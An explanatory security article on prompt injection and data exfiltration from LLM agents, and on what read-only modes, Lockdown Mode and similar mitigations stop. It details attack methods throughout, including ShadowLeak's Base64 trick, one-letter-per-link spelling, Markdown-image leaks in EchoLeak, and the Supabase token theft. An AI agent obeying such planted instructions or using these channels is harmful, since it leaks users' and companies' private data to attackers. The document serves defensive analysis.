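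Propagation makes cleanup harder because deleting the original entry leaves the later ones in place. Searching for the attacker's exact words may not find them all. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that programs that write memories may summarise or rephrase what they receive, and that the attack still works as long as the meaning survives.

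Both experiments follow planted text through an agent's own memory. They don't measure how far it would spread through a mailbox shared by several agents and employees. The refund example is therefore less well tested, although each step uses something the assistant does every day.

### What a read-only mode prevents, and what is already there

In read-only mode, an agent can use only a connector's read actions. It can't use that connector to delete or change records, send messages, share files or spend money, even if an attacker misleads it or it makes a mistake. With read-only access to mail, the support assistant could not have sent Friday's summary, so the stranger's claim would have stayed in the ticket unless an employee copied it into an email.

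The hotel attack would still work, because `find_hotels` is a read action and the malicious app, not the agent, posts the false message. False memories can still form if the application saves them through its own memory feature, which a connector's settings don't control.

Switching the assistant to read-only limits what it can do from then on, but doesn't change what the mailbox already contains. If the company makes the switch on Tuesday, the assistant can still find Friday's summary on Wednesday and repeat its claim that a customer needs no order number. Someone with write access has to find and remove every copy of the claim. The assistant can help search for copies, but it can no longer delete them or send the team a correction.

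## How data leaves through tools that only read

Without any write tools, the support assistant can't email a contract to a stranger, but it can still leak the contract's terms in the web addresses it requests. In an example from OpenAI, ChatGPT gives someone looking for a car a link to a car search service, and opening the link also tells the service that the user lives in London. That disclosure helps the user, but an attacker can try to make the model put other data in the address. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites commonly log the addresses visitors request. An attacker who runs a website can therefore collect the data from its logs.

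A read action can leak data if the model can influence the request and an outsider can see that request. This is true of a web fetch but not of a search in the company's own mailbox. Data can also leave when an application loads an image while displaying an answer, or when a connector's operator passes a request on to its own suppliers.

### Search terms

ChatGPT's deep research mode reads a user's sources, often for more than ten minutes, and then writes a report. When the security researcher Johann Rehberger tested it, OpenAI accepted a custom connector for this mode only if it offered exactly two tools, `search` and `fetch`. This rule excluded tools that change or delete data, but Rehberger wanted to know whether data could still move from one connector to another.

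Embrace The Red describes the test in his blog post *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data*. He built a connector named Remote Matrix that had the two required tools and logged every query it received. He connected it and Linear, an issue tracker for software teams, to ChatGPT and asked for a table of all open issues. To make a leak more likely, he planted instructions in Linear tickets and in a Remote Matrix tool description.

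ChatGPT followed an instruction in the tool description to write its queries in the voice of a caveman. The queries also contained sensitive details from the Linear tickets. In one query, ChatGPT combined information about a production service and its credentials from several tickets. The agent had only read Linear and searched Remote Matrix, but whoever ran Remote Matrix could find the credentials in its log.

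Linear also still held a ticket that Rehberger had planted while testing a different agent. The ticket apparently led ChatGPT to look for a Slack tool to post a message. ChatGPT presumably found none, because he had connected only Linear and Remote Matrix. The lack of a write tool prevented that message but not the search queries.

Rehberger controlled both connectors and gives no success rate. A real attacker would have to persuade someone to use a malicious connector in the same session as their private data. Ordinary web search can leak data without a malicious connector. According to OpenAI's documentation, which Rehberger quotes, ChatGPT can use information from connectors when it writes web search queries, and he found that these queries go to Bing and Shopify. If an employee asks the support assistant whether a supplier is in financial trouble, the assistant might search the web for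 the supplier's name and a disputed sum from a contract. The search company probably has no interest in the dispute, but the contract may still forbid disclosing it.

Rehberger advises users not to combine sensitive sources with untrusted connectors in one research task. ChatGPT also lists its queries in a side panel, but a user who notices a leak there will probably be too late to stop it. OpenAI has since described a check that covers searches in deep research. If the check detects that a query would send a third party something the assistant learned in the conversation, it either asks the user to confirm or blocks the query.

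### The address of a page

An attacker who uses a connector needs someone to install it, but anyone can put up a website for an agent to visit. In 2025, the security company Radware demonstrated an attack that exploited this in ChatGPT's deep research, which could read the user's Gmail and browse the web.

According to Radware's *ShadowLeak*, the attack begins with an email that can hide its instructions in tiny or white text. When the user later asks the agent for research on the day's emails, it reads the attacker's email along with a message from the personnel department containing an employee's name and home address. The agent then puts those details into a web address on the attacker's server and opens it. The attack requires permission to read mail and fetch pages, and the user doesn't have to click anything.

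Radware's first attempts failed because the agent recognised the request as malicious. When the researchers disguised the request, the agent still found the address suspicious and searched for it online instead of opening it. They then specified the browsing tool and told the agent to keep trying, which worked some of the time, but the agent often left out the personal data. Finally, they told it to encode the data in Base64, a standard encoding that anyone can reverse, and presented this as a security measure. Radware thinks this worked because the software that carried out the request then received only a harmless-looking string.

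Radware reports a 100% success rate in repeated tests but doesn't say how many it ran. The email closely resembles the one that worked in 50% of the tests OpenAI described. Radware wrote several versions, so the two figures may not refer to the same text.

The agent's request came from OpenAI's servers, so it never passed through the user's browser or the company's network, where security software might have caught it. Radware stresses this point and sells protection for agents, but the point applies to any agent that fetches pages from its provider's servers. Radware reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI had fixed it by early August.

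A tool's name may not reveal that it can send data out. In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025), an agent summarised a blog post containing hidden instructions, looked up confidential company data and sent it to an outside server using its web search tool. An administrator who enables a tool called "search" should therefore find out whether it only sends search terms to a search company or can also open any address the model writes.

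OpenAI responded to attacks of this kind by allowing ChatGPT to open web addresses only exactly as it found them, so it could no longer add an employee's name to the end of one. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a way around this restriction. The attacker's email lists an address for each letter and digit, plus one for a space, and ChatGPT spells out the secret by opening the matching addresses one at a time. Radware reported this in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in December.

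### A choice among links

Anthropic had also kept Claude's web fetch tool from opening addresses that Claude made up. The tool would open an address only if it appeared in the user's message, in web search results or as a link on a page the tool had already fetched. Software enforced these conditions, so an attacker could not bypass them by manipulating the model. When Anthropic released the tool to developers in September 2025, it still warned of "residual risk" in the documentation, as Willison noted at the time.

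*The Memory Heist* (Paul, 2026) shows how an attacker could exploit the permission to follow links. Ayush Paul built a website whose home page linked to a page for each letter of the alphabet. The page for "a" linked to "aa", "ab" and so on, and the server generated each new page when Claude requested it. Paul told Claude to spell his name by following the links. His server recorded requests for `/a`, `/ay`, `/ayu` and so on, and the tenth request completed "ayush-paul". Each address was linked from the previous page, so the tool's conditions allowed all ten requests.

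At that stage, Claude was knowingly following Paul's instructions. Getting it to leak data without the user's consent was harder, and his simpler attempts were unreliable. He eventually disguised the site as a coffee shop with a fake security check that appeared to come from Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from bots. The check asked AI assistants to identify their users. According to Willison (2026), the site showed the check only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude. Claude revealed the user's name, home city and employer.

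Claude's memory adds a summary of the user's recent conversations to every new one, so Claude already had the details and Paul didn't need to connect a mailbox or document store.

To see how much one fetch can reveal, suppose a page has n links and the attacker considers each equally likely. The agent's choice then carries

log₂(n) bits,

where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. For 26 links, this is log₂(26), or about 4.7 bits, which is enough to identify one letter. A name therefore leaks in about as many fetches as it has letters. Paul's later pages also had a link for the hyphen, which raised the figure to nearly 4.8 bits.

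With n links on each page, an agent that makes k fetches has chosen one of nᵏ possible sequences, so adding links reduces the number of fetches an attacker needs. With 676 links per page, one for every pair of letters, a ten-letter name takes five fetches. A 16-digit card number takes 16 fetches with ten links per page, or six with 1,000. One fetch from a page with a "yes" link and a "no" link can reveal whether a company plans to cut jobs.

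Long documents are much safer. At one character per fetch, leaking a 3,000-character contract would take 3,000 fetches, and someone would probably notice, or the agent would stop first. In the ShadowLeak attack, a single request carried a full name and home address. Stopping a model from writing its own URLs therefore greatly reduces what an attacker can steal, even if passwords and names can still get out.

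Anthropic fixed the flaw by preventing the web fetch tool from following links on pages it had fetched. Willison reports that the tool can now open only addresses that the user has entered or that Claude's search tool has returned. Anthropic paid Paul no bounty, saying it had already found the flaw internally. The fix makes Claude less useful for browsing and may leave a smaller version of the leak. If one search returned ten pages from an attacker's site, Claude's choice of which one to open could still leak about 3.3 bits (log₂ 10).

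OpenAI instead limits which web addresses ChatGPT can open automatically. Its crawler records public addresses without access to anyone's conversations. ChatGPT can automatically open an address the crawler has already recorded, because such an address is unlikely to contain a particular user's secrets. For any other address, the agent has to try another site or the user sees a warning.

An attacker can still spell out data by having the agent open addresses that the crawler has recorded, one for each character. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* notes that 36 pages, one for each letter and digit, would be enough, and that a larger blog probably already has that many in the index. OpenAI's paper acknowledges the problem. Rehberger suggests blocking the agent from opening the same address twice in a session, which would make it harder to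 spell words with repeated letters.

Radware had already used a technique that would get around Rehberger's rule. To keep the letters in order, it gave each character a separate address for each position in the word. A ten-character secret would then need 360 indexed pages instead of 36, which is more work to prepare, but the agent would never open the same page twice.

### Images and links that load by themselves

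The application that displays an agent's answer can leak data even if the agent itself fetches nothing. Many applications display answers written in Markdown, a formatting notation that can include images. The model writes the image's address, and the user's browser requests the image from that address as soon as the answer appears. If the model has put a customer's invoice in the address, whoever runs the image's server receives the invoice. Turning off every write action in every connector doesn't prevent this, because the agent only has to write an answer.

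*Trust No AI* (2024) describes this as one of the most common security flaws in applications built on language models and lists 11 affected products, including ChatGPT, Claude and GitHub Copilot Chat. Rehberger reported it to OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. Microsoft fixed it in Bing Chat that May, and OpenAI added a first check in December.

The flaw reappeared in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their company's mail and files. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes an attack discovered by the security company Aim Labs. It is "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to open a message or click a link. An outsider emails instructions to an employee, and Copilot later retrieves the email while answering the employee's question. Copilot follows the instructions and writes internal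 data into the address of an image. The browser then requests the image, which sends the data out.

Microsoft's defences against this included a classifier that tries to recognise prompt injections, a filter that removed suspicious links from answers, and a content security policy, which tells the browser which domains it may load images from. *EchoLeak* (2025) recounts how the researchers got past the classifier and wrote the link in a less common Markdown format that the filter missed. They then sent the image request through a Microsoft Teams address, which the policy allowed and which passed the request on to an outside server. Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished its fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

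The mail application Superhuman had a similar content policy with a different gap. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes how the policy blocked images from unknown domains but allowed them from the domain that hosts Google Docs. Google Forms, a survey tool, uses the same domain. A form's owner can create a link that contains an answer and submits it when opened.

In PromptArmor's demonstration, the attacker created a Google form and sent the user an email with planted instructions. When the user asked for a summary of recent mail, the agent copied other emails into a link to the form and presented the link as an image. The browser followed the link to load the image, and Google saved the emails as a response to the form. The user did not have to open the malicious email. One answer from the agent leaked the full text of several emails, and another leaked parts of more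 than 40.

Browsers load images with the same kind of request they use to read a page. By convention, these requests should not change anything on the server, but Google Forms stores the data it receives. The attacker therefore got a new record in his form even though the agent and the browser were only reading.

Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features on the first working day after PromptArmor's report in December 2025. In April 2026, PromptArmor reported the same combination of an image and a Google Form in OpenAI's Codex, and OpenAI has since fixed the vulnerability.

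Chat applications can also leak data when they fetch a linked page to display a preview. If an agent posts a link with data in its URL in Slack or Telegram, the preview request can send that data to the linked site before anyone clicks. PromptArmor found that OpenClaw, an AI agent that people can talk to through such applications, was exposed to this by default on Telegram. The agent's developer may have been careful about images in its own interface without considering Telegram's link previews.

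### Data passed on to a connector's suppliers

A connector's operator may use other companies' services to answer a request, so data can reach companies the user doesn't expect, even without an attack. For *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI*, PromptArmor reviewed all 487 connectors then in Claude's directory and their 7,517 tools, and judged 189 of the connectors (39%) highly likely to call a second AI service.

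Only 386 tools, about 5% of the total, accounted for that figure. The largest group, with 109 tools, generates text, images or other content. Another 85 search by meaning instead of exact words, and 81 summarise material or answer questions about it. Most people would probably consider the last two groups tools for reading.

Zoom's connector, for example, has a tool that searches recorded meetings. If the support assistant searches for the meeting in which staff discussed a customer's medical complaint, it might include her name and condition in the query. Zoom may then send the query to any of 12 AI suppliers. The company has approved Zoom, but it may never have checked whether those suppliers keep the data, train models on it or process it in another country.

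PromptArmor sells software that monitors vendors for this sort of change, so it benefits from reporting a large number. The title of its report is also more definite than the evidence, because PromptArmor assessed how likely each tool was to use outside AI and doesn't report tracing any requests. A vendor's supplier is usually bound by a contract, unlike the person reading the logs in the ShadowLeak attack. The larger risk for most companies is that they break a promise to their own customers about where data goes.

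A company can ask each vendor for a list of its suppliers and turn off the tools that use unsuitable suppliers. This works only while the list stays accurate, and PromptArmor warns that a vendor can replace the model behind a tool without telling anyone.

### Remedies and their known failures

| Channel | Remedy | Known failure |
|---|---|---|
| Search terms | Ask the user before sending private data, or block the query | Software may not recognise data that the model has encoded or reworded |
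| Address of a fetched page | Let the agent open only fixed addresses | The agent's choice among the addresses carries data |
| Address of a fetched page | Give the agent a cached copy of the page | If no copy exists and the provider fetches one, the request reaches the site |
| Fetched pages and images | Allow only listed domains | A listed domain may store data for strangers or forward requests elsewhere |
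| Images in an answer | Block images from outside | Another part of the application may still load them |
| A connector's suppliers | Check the suppliers and turn off unsuitable tools | The vendor can change suppliers or models |

Domain lists have failed in several ways besides those in the Copilot and Superhuman attacks. Salesforce's AI agent could load images only from listed domains, but Salesforce had let one domain's registration expire. Willison describes how researchers registered it and used it to receive customers' contact details. The default list for Antigravity, Google's coding application, included a service that lets anyone create an address and view the requests sent to it. The list for Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, included the domain for Anthropic's developer service. An attacker could plant their own access key for that service and have the agent upload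 the victim's files to the attacker's account.

In each of these cases, the person who made the list had a plausible reason to trust the domain or had forgotten about it. To judge a domain, that person would need to know what every service on it lets strangers do, and keep checking as the services change. OpenAI adds that many legitimate sites redirect visitors to other sites, so a check on the first domain can miss the final destination. A very short list avoids more of these problems, but it produces frequent warnings, which users learn to click through.

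Blocking outside images is simpler, provided developers find every place where the application can load one. *Takedown* (2025) examined a coding agent that could draw diagrams from text. An attacker could have the agent include an outside image in a diagram, and the diagram tool loaded it without asking for approval. Similarly, Rehberger found that OpenAI had left its check on image addresses out of the ChatGPT apps for Macs and iPhones.

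Cached pages offer stronger protection against leaks through web fetches. If the provider stores copies of public pages and the agent can read only those copies, a site's owner learns nothing from the addresses the model writes or the links it chooses. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode restricts browsing in this way. The agent can't read pages that are too new or obscure to have a stored copy. The provider also must not fetch a missing page on request. A cache that fills up as the agent browses would not have stopped Paul, because Claude never asked his server for the same page twice.

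## What a read-only mode stops and what it leaves

A company can set up the support assistant in three ways. With full access, the assistant has all its read and write tools. In read-only mode, it keeps only its read actions, including live web fetches. The strictest setup also blocks outbound requests, so the assistant can read only web pages its provider has already stored.

| Effect | Full access | Read-only | Read-only with outbound requests blocked |
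|---|---|---|---|
| Theft through a write action | Possible | Stopped | Stopped |
| Theft through a read request | Possible | Possible | Stopped, but the displayed answer can still leak |
| Deleting or altering records | Possible | Stopped | Stopped |
| Messages in the user's name | Possible | Stopped | Stopped |
| Planted text for later sessions | Possible | Partly stopped | Partly stopped |
| A false answer the user acts on | Possible | Possible | Possible |

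"Stopped" assumes that the setting really withholds every write tool, which some settings fail to do.

Stealing data through a write action requires a tool that posts, sends or shares. Read-only mode removes all of these tools, so blocking outbound requests adds no further protection against this kind of theft.

An attacker can steal data through an agent's read requests even if the agent has no write tools, and users are unlikely to notice. In the *Silent Egress* (2026) tests, 95% of successful attacks sent the data out only through network requests, while the agent's final answer looked harmless. Having the agent read stored web pages instead of live ones stops this kind of theft because no request reaches the attacker's site.

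There is a realistic threat that an agent with full access will delete or alter data. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models with planted instructions, which succeeded in 79% or 91% of cases on average, depending on whether the agent made a plan first. Attacks that tampered with a workspace, such as by mislabelling unfinished tasks, usually succeeded most often. Attempts to destroy data were more likely to make the model cautious. A model's caution therefore seems to protect least against small changes, which people are also slow to notice. A read-only agent can't alter or delete data.

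An attacker can get an agent to send a message in the user's name by making the message look like part of the agent's task. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) includes tests in which the agent reads in a document that its task is complete only when it has delivered a reply to a certain recipient. An agent with no sending tool can at most write the message in its answer to the user.

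Read-only mode stops the assistant from copying planted text elsewhere, but later sessions can still read the original. In an experiment for *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), GPT-5.1 was supposed to save a malicious rule in a memory that GPT-4o would later read, but because of a bug it saved only the rule's name. GPT-4o still leaked data in half of 80 runs, most likely because it found the original malicious document in a store that both models shared. Blocking outbound requests doesn't remove such documents or turn off the application's own memory feature.

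No setting in the table prevents a false answer, because the agent can give one without using a tool. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* also describes documents whose hidden text reverses a decision. The agent reports the reversed decision in its summary without mentioning the hidden text. An employee who relies on such a summary might refuse a refund that the company's policy allows.

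People can also leak information that the agent can't send itself. If the assistant isn't allowed to post replies, employees will probably paste its drafts into tickets. A planted instruction could cause the assistant to include the discount policy in a draft, and a hurried employee might post it without reading to the end.

### From twelve paths to three

The support assistant has three private sources: the tickets, the mailbox and the document store. It has four sinks: replying to a ticket, sending mail, sharing a file and fetching a web page. Everything it reads enters the same context, so data from any source can leave through any sink. (To leak an email by sharing a file, the assistant would first have to copy the email into one.) The number of paths is therefore

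sources × sinks = 3 × 4 = 12.

Read-only mode stops the assistant from replying, sending and sharing. That leaves three paths, all through web fetch. If the assistant can read only stored web pages, those paths are removed too.

The displayed answer is a fifth sink, and no connector setting controls it. Including it, there are 15 paths with full access, 6 in read-only mode and 3 with stored web pages. To close the last three, the company needs an application that doesn't load images or other content from outside when it shows an answer.

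*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) supports treating the display separately. It models EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, as a program that requests an image in every run. The fact that a request occurs reveals nothing, but its address can vary with the private data and so leak it. In the model, the leak is fixed by withdrawing permission to fetch images as soon as the session reads any untrusted text, but not by a list of allowed domains.

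Cutting the paths from 12 to 3 does not cut the risk by 75%, because an attacker needs only one path that works. Suppose that each path has the same chance p of working and that the paths are independent. The chance that at least one of n paths works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance that a single path works | At least one of 12 works | At least one of 3 works | Fall in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.4% | 3.0% | 74% |
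| 10% | 71.8% | 27.1% | 62% |
| 50% | Over 99.9% | 87.5% | 12% |

The fall is close to 75% only if each path is very unlikely to work. Removing nine paths helps much less against a capable attacker.

Real paths are neither equally difficult nor independent, and an attacker who knows the system will choose the easiest one. If that is web fetch, removing the nine other paths changes almost nothing, because the attacker can still reach all three sources. But if web fetch opens only addresses that the user has typed, the three remaining paths may be so difficult that the risk falls by far more than 75%. A company therefore learns more from the difficulty of its easiest remaining path than from the number of paths.

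### The Supabase leak

Supabase, the database service in one of the ticket demonstrations above, offers an MCP server that lets agents query its databases. *6th July 2025* (Willison, 2025) describes the attack, which a team at General Analysis demonstrated. A developer keeps an application's support tickets in a Supabase database and connects the coding tool Cursor to it. An attacker files a ticket telling the agent to read a table called `integration_tokens` and add its contents to the ticket as a new message. When the developer asks Cursor for the latest tickets, it follows the planted instructions and inserts the tokens where the attacker can see them.

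The attacker's own account could not have read that table. Supabase databases can use row-level security, rules that determine which rows each user may see. Cursor connected through the `service_role` database role, which bypasses those rules.

Willison points out that most such attacks depend on a user combining several MCP servers, whereas this server supplied the whole lethal trifecta by itself. A single tool, `execute_sql`, was enough because it can run both read and write queries. Supabase also offers a setting that limits the server to one project, but this would not have helped either, since the tickets and the tokens were in the same database.

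Supabase already had a read-only setting and recommended it, but developers had to turn it on when they connected the server. According to Supabase, the setting makes `execute_sql` run every query as a database user who can only read. It also disables tools that make other changes, such as deploying code or pausing a project. With the setting on, the attempt to insert the tokens into the ticket would have failed, and the attacker would have received nothing by that route.

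In read-only mode, Cursor would still have read the ticket and could then have read the tokens. Supabase says in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that prompt injection remains its "number one concern" even in read-only mode, because planted text can make a model output personal data. The tokens might have appeared on the developer's screen, which would not yet be theft. But they would also have been in Cursor's context, and Cursor could have sent them to an attacker through any other tool that can make web requests. Willison considers the risk enormous even with a read-only server.

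Supabase disputed part of the account, saying that no one had reported a customer's data leaking through MCP and that its server does not bypass row-level security. But it added that the server may run with higher privileges, as it did in this case, where row-level security did not protect the tokens.

Supabase also wrapped query results in warnings that tell the model not to obey commands in the data. It tested the warnings on weaker models, which are easier to mislead, and found that the warnings reduced the risk without eliminating it. Supabase's documentation now includes a very similar ticket attack as an example. Supabase advises developers not to connect the server to a live application's database, and to use read-only mode if they must connect to real data. The web address that Supabase's dashboard generates for connecting an agent includes the read-only setting, but a developer who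 types the plain address still gets a server that can write.

These changes still depend heavily on what developers do. Supabase acknowledges that many people who build applications with AI have no separate test database and work directly on the live one, so following its main advice would require them to change how they work. Narrower access tokens might make safety less dependent on developers' habits. Supabase (2026) began testing tokens limited to particular projects and permissions in August, but they had a known compatibility problem with the MCP server.

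### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is an optional ChatGPT setting that resembles the strictest column of the table. It is designed to stop stolen data from leaving, even if a planted instruction has misled the model. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes it as meant for a small number of people with high security needs, such as executives, and unnecessary for most users. OpenAI first offered it to organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June.

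According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, the setting does more than restrict browsing to stored pages. ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers, and it can't retrieve them from the web. It can't download files for analysis, although users can still upload their own. Users can't give network access to code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace. The setting also turns off agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out longer tasks on websites, and deep research, the mode that Radware and Rehberger attacked.

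The effect on apps depends on the account. On personal accounts and small-business accounts that customers set up themselves, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services and write actions when these conflict with its protections. In workspaces that an organisation manages, the administrator decides which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI gives those administrators a ranking by the risk of data theft:

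| Action | OpenAI's ranking |
|---|---|
| Reading or writing through an untrusted app | High |
| Writing through a trusted app when an attacker might see the result | High |
| Writing through a trusted app when only trusted people can see the result | Medium, but riskier than reading |
| Reading through a trusted app | Medium |
| Searching an index of company data that administrators manage | Medium |

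The ranking depends on whether the app is trusted as well as on whether the agent reads or writes. Reading through an untrusted app is high risk because the app's operator receives the query. Rehberger, for example, received details from Linear tickets that ChatGPT had put into its searches. Reading through a trusted app leaves no new record for an attacker to find, but it can give the agent private data that then leaks through another app.

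For trusted apps, the risk ranking of a write action depends on who can see the record or message it leaves behind. An attacker who makes ChatGPT copy a contract into a note gains nothing if only the legal team can open the note, but gets the contract if ChatGPT posts it as a reply on the attacker's ticket. OpenAI advises administrators not to enable a write action unless they can confirm that attackers can't see the record or message it creates.

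Under this ranking, the support assistant's ticket replies would be high risk because anyone can open a ticket. Sending mail would also be high risk if the model can choose the recipient. Adding a note to a file that only staff can open would be medium risk, and so would deleting that file, even if it were the company's only copy of its refund policy. The ranking covers theft but not damage, so an administrator who uses it to decide which write tools to enable has to assess deletion and alteration separately.

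OpenAI states several limits to the setting. Instructions planted in a stored page or an uploaded file can still reach the model and lead to a wrong answer. The setting doesn't change ChatGPT's memory or users' ability to share a conversation, and it doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Data may still leave through enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques. Users can also turn the setting off for a single chat, and may be tempted to when it gets in their way.

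Willison (2026), in *5th June 2026*, thought that Lockdown Mode looked "really good", but researchers later found a way to get data out that it did not block. In November, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that they had used popups written in HTML, the code that web pages are made of, to obtain a user's entire chat history. Capstone Technologies Group's *ChatGPT Lockdown Mode Bypass Exfiltrates Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) credits the security company Check Point with the discovery, traces the leak to HTML previews in ChatGPT's desktop app, and dates OpenAI's fix to 18 September. Because the attack used the display rather than a connector, turning off every app would probably not have stopped it.

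### Tests with and without a write tool

No published experiment appears to have run the same attacks on an agent with all its tools and then on the same agent with only read actions, though two experiments come close.

*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib et al., 2026) tested agents that help run computer networks. In each scenario, the model received a task and a text such as a ticket or an alert, then chose one of six simulated tools. One tool changed the network's configuration, and another read its internal layout, which can be sensitive. Three small models each faced 80 attacks. With nothing blocked, they took an unsafe action in 198 of the 240 runs (82.5%), changing the configuration in 186 and reading the layout in 12.

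When the researchers blocked the configuration tool, unsafe actions fell to 12, or 5%, but all of the attacks meant to obtain sensitive information still succeeded. The drop was so large mainly because nearly all the attacks targeted the blocked tool. If half of them had been meant to reveal the network's layout instead, far more would still have succeeded.

The blocked agent was not fully read-only, because it could still open incident tickets. The test also ended after one tool call, so it could not show whether a model that had read the layout would find a way to send it out. The models tested had seven or eight billion parameters and are much weaker than current ones, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to how today's agents would behave. The layout reads, however, did not depend on the models' ability, since no one had blocked them.

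The second experiment, from *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (Cheng and Tsao, 2026), took the sending tool away from the agent that reads mail. Cheng and Tsao started with 22,899 malicious emails from an earlier competition, each meant to make an email assistant send an unauthorised message. Of these, 649 (2.8%) succeeded against GPT-5-mini running in OpenClaw with a sending tool. Cheng and Tsao then reran those 649 with two agents. One read the emails but could only store a summary, and the other saw only the summary but could send mail.

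Two of the 649 attacks (0.31%) succeeded. None succeeded when the reader had to put its summary into fixed fields for the sender, subject, main points and actions to take. Every attack needed the sending tool, which the system as a whole still had. In a fully read-only system, the success rate would be zero by design.

Cheng and Tsao describe the separation as 323 times better than the single agent, but the true improvement is probably somewhat smaller. They kept only the emails that had worked once against the single agent, and some of those might have failed on a second attempt because a model's behaviour varies between runs. The attackers also wrote their emails for a single agent and had no chance to adapt.

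In their experiment, withholding the tool did not stop planted content from reaching 63.7% of the structured summaries, although none of those summaries led to an unauthorised email. Withholding the tool would not have protected a person reading the summaries from a false claim.

### What users give up

A read-only support assistant can find an invoice and draft an answer about it, but an employee has to post the answer. This restriction matters little to someone who mostly asks questions about documents, but it removes much of the benefit for a team that bought the assistant to answer tickets. Shayoni and colleagues measured an extreme case in which blocking the configuration tool also blocked all 30 legitimate, approved changes in their test.

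Two experiments with AgentDojo, a common test of prompt injection, suggest how much the effect of restricting tools on ordinary tasks can vary. In both, a model acted as a filter, reading the user's task and removing tools that seemed irrelevant before the agent started. This is milder than read-only mode because the filter can keep a write tool that the task needs. In *NOMOS* (2026), 11.8% of attacks succeeded with the filter, and the agent's success at ordinary tasks fell from 79.2% to 58.3% because the filter had removed tools that some tasks required. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), 6.5% of attacks got past the filter, and the agent completed 69.7% of ordinary tasks, about as many as without it.

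The loss in *NOMOS* is ten runs out of 48. Because those runs repeated the same tasks three times, a few misjudged tasks could account for most of it. The other result covers 76 tasks. Together, the results suggest that removing tools greatly reduces performance when the tasks need them but has little effect otherwise. An organisation would have to look at its own tasks to know which result to expect.

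The same holds for blocking outbound requests, which is most limiting when a task needs a very recent page or has to upload something. In a small pilot for *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), attacks had an unauthorised effect in 7 of 14 runs with no defence, and in none when the agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment. The sandbox also blocked both legitimate uploads in the test. Allowing requests to approved destinations made the uploads work again, but the agent also delivered sensitive content to one of those destinations.

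## Where a read-only limit is enforced and how it fails

A company can try to make its support assistant read-only by telling the model not to change anything, blocking the write tools in the chat application, or connecting the assistant through an account that can't write. These limits look the same in ordinary use, because the assistant answers questions and sends no mail. The difference shows when an attacker misleads the model or a programmer makes a mistake.

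| Limit | Who enforces it | What it can guarantee | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model | The model | Nothing | Planted text, or the model's own error |
| Tool label | The client, if it honours the label | Nothing, if the server is untrusted | A false label, or a client that ignores it |
| Client setting | The chat application or its provider | The agent can't call a blocked tool through that product | Another client, or a write tool labelled as a read |
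| Server flag | The connector's server | The server refuses write tools while the flag is on | A bug, or someone turning the flag off |
| Token scope | The connected service | The service refuses writes that use that token | A token with broader scopes |
| Account role | The connected service | The service refuses writes from that account | A role with more rights than the agent needs |
| Network limit | Whoever runs the network or sandbox | No request reaches an unlisted address | Writes and leaks through a listed address |

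The rows are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest. The network limit comes last because neither the agent nor the connector can switch it off, but it mainly protects against theft. A request to delete a file usually goes to the same address as a request to read it, so a filter that checks only addresses lets both through.

### An instruction to the model

The simplest limit is a rule in the assistant's prompt that it must never send mail. The model then has to both interpret each ticket and enforce the rule, so text that misleads it about the task can also mislead it about the rule. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) calls prompts a "brittle last guardrail" for this reason.

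One study tested agents built on four models, using simulated versions of two ticketing systems, Jira and ServiceNow. Some agents were restricted only by their prompts. For others, a separate program also checked each call before it reached the service and filtered the response. A run failed if protected data reached the model's context or its answer, or if the agent completed a forbidden change. The failure rate was 57.6% with prompts alone and 0.2% when the program was added.

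These failures include reads as well as writes, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of a read-only limit. The tests also included attacks that adapted to the agent's responses. The drop was smaller, 41.2 percentage points, when the researchers gave each cluster of trials equal weight. The researchers work for Redpanda, which uses a fuller version of the program in its own product. Even so, a drop this large is hard to dismiss, and the agents in both groups had the same prompts.

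With the program, agents fulfilled 60.9% of requests, compared with 79.1% for the prompted agents. But they fulfilled more requests safely, because many of the prompted agents' successes had involved a leak or a forbidden change.

### MCP's four hints

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server can attach labels, called annotations, to its tools. Four of these are true-or-false values that describe a tool's behaviour. In March 2026, the protocol's maintainers reviewed how well annotations work.

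| Hint | What it tells the client when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't modify its environment | False |
| `destructiveHint` | Any changes may destroy data, not just add to it | True |
| `idempotentHint` | The client can safely repeat a call with the same arguments | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside entities, not a closed set of data | True |

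If a tool has no labels, a client should assume by default that the tool can change and destroy data, that repeating a call is unsafe, and that the tool reaches outside parties. Many servers ship without labels, and clients vary in how strictly they apply these defaults.

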